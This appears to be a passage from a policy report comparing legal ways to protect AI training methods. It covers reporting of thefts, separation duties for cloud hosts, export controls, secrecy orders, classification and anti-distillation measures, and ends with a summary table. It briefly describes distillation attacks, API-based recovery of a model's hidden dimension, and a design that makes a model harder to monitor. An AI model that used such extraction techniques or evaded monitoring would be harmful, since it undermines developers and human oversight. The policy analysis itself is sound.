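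A theft like the one in 2023 would fit that description. The Force's leaders have said they won't tolerate "delayed notification", but its first official meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that stayed silent.

A reporting law would also need a threshold, or companies would have to report every overheard conversation. The law could cover any finding that took more than 10^24 FLOP of experiments to obtain, such as Microsoft AI's comparison of two data mixes, which took about 5.5 times that much. But many valuable methods take little compute to discover, so the law would also have to cover anything a company places under its strictest label. Companies might then use that label less, so auditors would have to check for that.

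The reports should state what kind of information leaked and how, without revealing the information itself. Suppliers such as Mercor should have the same reporting duty.

### Separation duties for hosts and suppliers

A small developer that rents chips from a competitor may have little power to negotiate a contract that protects its information. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information, but the warning didn't create a rule.

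Other industries already have rules of this kind. Under US telecoms law, a phone company that receives a competitor's confidential information to provide a service may use it only for that service, and not for its own marketing. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. The Act covers a cloud service only after the European Commission has designated that service. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

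An AI version of the rule could bar anyone who sees a tenant's bills, power use or files from working on the host's own models. It could also require a record each time the host's staff open a tenant's files. Data suppliers and testing firms could keep separate teams for rival customers. A regulator could inspect the records, and a tenant could sue if the host broke the rule.

Large hosts could probably staff a separate team for each developer, but a testing firm with twelve employees couldn't split them among five developers. The rule could exempt small firms from the separate-team requirement while still forbidding them to pass information on. It would also have to allow sharing that the owner has agreed to, such as the sharing covered by Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research.

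Separation would help competition by making it safer for a developer to rent chips from a rival. It wouldn't have prevented the breach at Mercor, where outsiders stole the data. It should have little effect on safety disclosure as long as testers remain free to tell regulators about hazards.

### Export controls on technical knowledge

US export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods. Telling a foreign engineer in California about a controlled technology counts as an export to her country, unless she is a permanent resident or has certain kinds of protected status. If the recipe firm's methods were controlled, the firm might need a licence before telling a new Chinese engineer that twelve layers work as well as twenty-four.

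In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of weights for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover the methods for producing those weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, also from January 2025, would go much further. It would ban the export of AI technology and intellectual property to China, along with much joint research. The government could prosecute a company that sold a training method to a Chinese partner. Stealing a method is already illegal, so the ban would help against theft mainly when the theft itself is hard to prove.

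Export controls also generally don't cover published information, so a company barred from explaining a method to a Chinese employee could still publish it for anyone in China to read. And a control on China doesn't address leaks between American developers.

The controls would place a heavy burden on research. Every research team with foreign members would need to know which conversations require a licence, and cautious managers might leave those members out. The controls could also stop safety researchers from explaining a dangerous design to foreign colleagues unless they included an exemption.

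### Secrecy orders and classification

Some physicists kept nuclear research secret before governments required it. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists measured less pure graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but Aschenbrenner uses Szilard's campaign for secrecy as a precedent for AI.

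The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US government to keep a private invention secret. If an agency decides that publishing a patent would harm national security, the patent office withholds it and orders the inventor not to disclose the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. Inventors can claim compensation for their losses, but those who disobey risk two years in prison. Around 6,000 orders are in force.

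This law would cover few training methods, because it applies to patent applications and developers rarely seek patents on the methods they most want to hide. Congress could extend it to unpatented methods, but officials would need a way to find those methods before they could restrict them. A secrecy order can also suppress ordinary research by mistake. In 1978 the patent office issued one on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months, after protests.

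The Atomic Energy Act is stricter than trade-secret law. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help. Applied to AI, such a law would punish the rival that discovered the recipe firm's 700-word limit through its own tests, which trade-secret law allows.

The nuclear law has also been hard to apply to information already in circulation. In 1979 a judge blocked *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An algorithmic secret can be as short as a sentence, so it might often spread before a court could stop it.

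Ordinary classification can't protect all training-run information, because it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A national project could bring training methods under government control, but work outside the project would remain unclassified unless Congress passed a new law.

Classification would deter some leaks that other rules don't, since a person who passed on a method in conversation could go to prison. But anyone who warned the press or an unauthorised tester about a dangerous design could also be prosecuted. Officials could reduce this risk by classifying the method but not its effects. The public could then learn that a new design makes a model harder to monitor without learning how to implement the design.

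### Why measures against distillation don't stop a leaked method

American companies already work together against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information with American developers.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* is meant to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April, a week after the bill was introduced.

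The problem continued after Astra's release. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* describes Chinese labs as a growing group of customers for the model. According to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), developers may find it fairly easy to stop direct attacks but harder to stop rivals that buy other people's conversations with a model.

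Distillation is easier to detect than a leaked method because it usually takes a very large number of requests to the developer's model, as Anthropic alleges in MiniMax's case. The developer can look for suspicious accounts, block them and tell other companies which signs to watch for. But someone can leak a method to a rival in one sentence of conversation, and the rival can use it without sending any requests to the developer's model.

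Companies can also cooperate more easily against distillation than against the theft of training methods. OpenAI can warn Anthropic about a suspicious account without revealing how it trains its models. If someone steals a method, a useful warning might reveal the method, and the suspect might work for one of the companies receiving the warning. Penalties aimed at foreign adversaries don't apply to domestic rivals.

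Limits on what an interface reveals can protect some facts about a model's design, such as the hidden dimension that Carlini and colleagues recovered, but not the records of how the developer trained it. The companies could also use the same channels to warn each other about a spy's recruiting methods, which they can describe without revealing any research.

### The case against more secrecy

Secrecy can give a small group more power than the public intended. One example is the dispute over the federal framework for testing advanced models, which the June executive order required. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics fear the unpublished framework may give some companies a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it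 can be seen and questioned". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks President Trump to publish the framework.

Publishing the framework wouldn't require any developer to reveal its methods, since a government can tell everyone which security rules a company must follow and still keep the company's data mix secret. The objection is harder to answer for classification, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether an official is protecting the country or a favoured company.

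The burden on foreign-born staff also has a precedent. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to fight Chinese economic espionage. It ended the programme in 2022 after civil rights groups and academics argued that it had encouraged suspicion of researchers of Chinese descent. A security programme that loses good researchers because of such suspicion may weaken a country's lead even if it prevents some theft. Rules based on access and behaviour, such as unusual downloads, avoid part of this problem.

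Secrecy also hides hazards. A strict secrecy law could have prevented the article about Astra, and so the outside criticism of the design, without requiring OpenAI to tell anyone else about the design. Any rule that punishes disclosure should therefore come with a safe way to report a dangerous design, even if the design is legal.

Finally, many secrets don't last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, and they take no position on which ones should stay secret. They also say it is highly contested whether the spread of methods that broadly improve AI helps or harms society. A few months' delay can still be valuable if the leading developer uses the time for safety work, but the public may gain little from the restrictions if the developer only increases its lead.

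Time limits would help with both problems. The government could require strong protection for a new method for a year, then drop the requirement unless the developer shows that rivals still haven't found the method.

Judged by the four questions, the best combination is a security standard that uses the House bill's test, a confidential duty to report thefts, and separation duties for hosts and suppliers. These measures protect more than weights without making ordinary research conversations a crime. Voluntary counterintelligence help is also worth having. Export controls and classification have much greater drawbacks and are hard to enforce against spoken leaks, which they would need to prevent.

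| Proposal | Status | Covers | Enforcement | Cost to research and competition | Effect on safety disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA security guidance (LaHood; Young and Kelly) | Introduced in 2025; House bill not law by January 2026 | Weights and methods; hacking and insiders | None; voluntary | Low | Small |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Introduced July 2026 | Weights | Commerce Department and auditors | Moderate; small developers exempt | Helpful, through outside audits |
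| Counterintelligence help (White House) | Policy since 2025; voluntary | All information; spies and insiders | Companies, with FBI help | Low for warnings; high if staff need clearances | Could discourage talks with outsiders |
| Theft-reporting system (Super Intelligence Force) | Planned | Breaches and hacks; details undecided | Unclear | Low | Helpful if civilian safety officials see the reports |
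| Separation duties for hosts and suppliers | Precedents in telecoms and EU platform law | Scale, code and data held by outside firms | Regulators and courts | Moderate; hard for small suppliers | Small if testers can report hazards |
| Export ban on know-how (Hawley) | Introduced January 2025 | Technology and methods going to China | Federal government | High, especially for foreign staff | Harmful without an exemption |
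| Classification or wider secrecy orders (Aschenbrenner favours clearances and prison for leaks) | Existing laws reach few private AI methods | Potentially everything, including conversation | Criminal courts | Very high | Very harmful without safe reporting channels |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, April 2026 | Extraction through a model's interface | Federal government | Probably low | Small |
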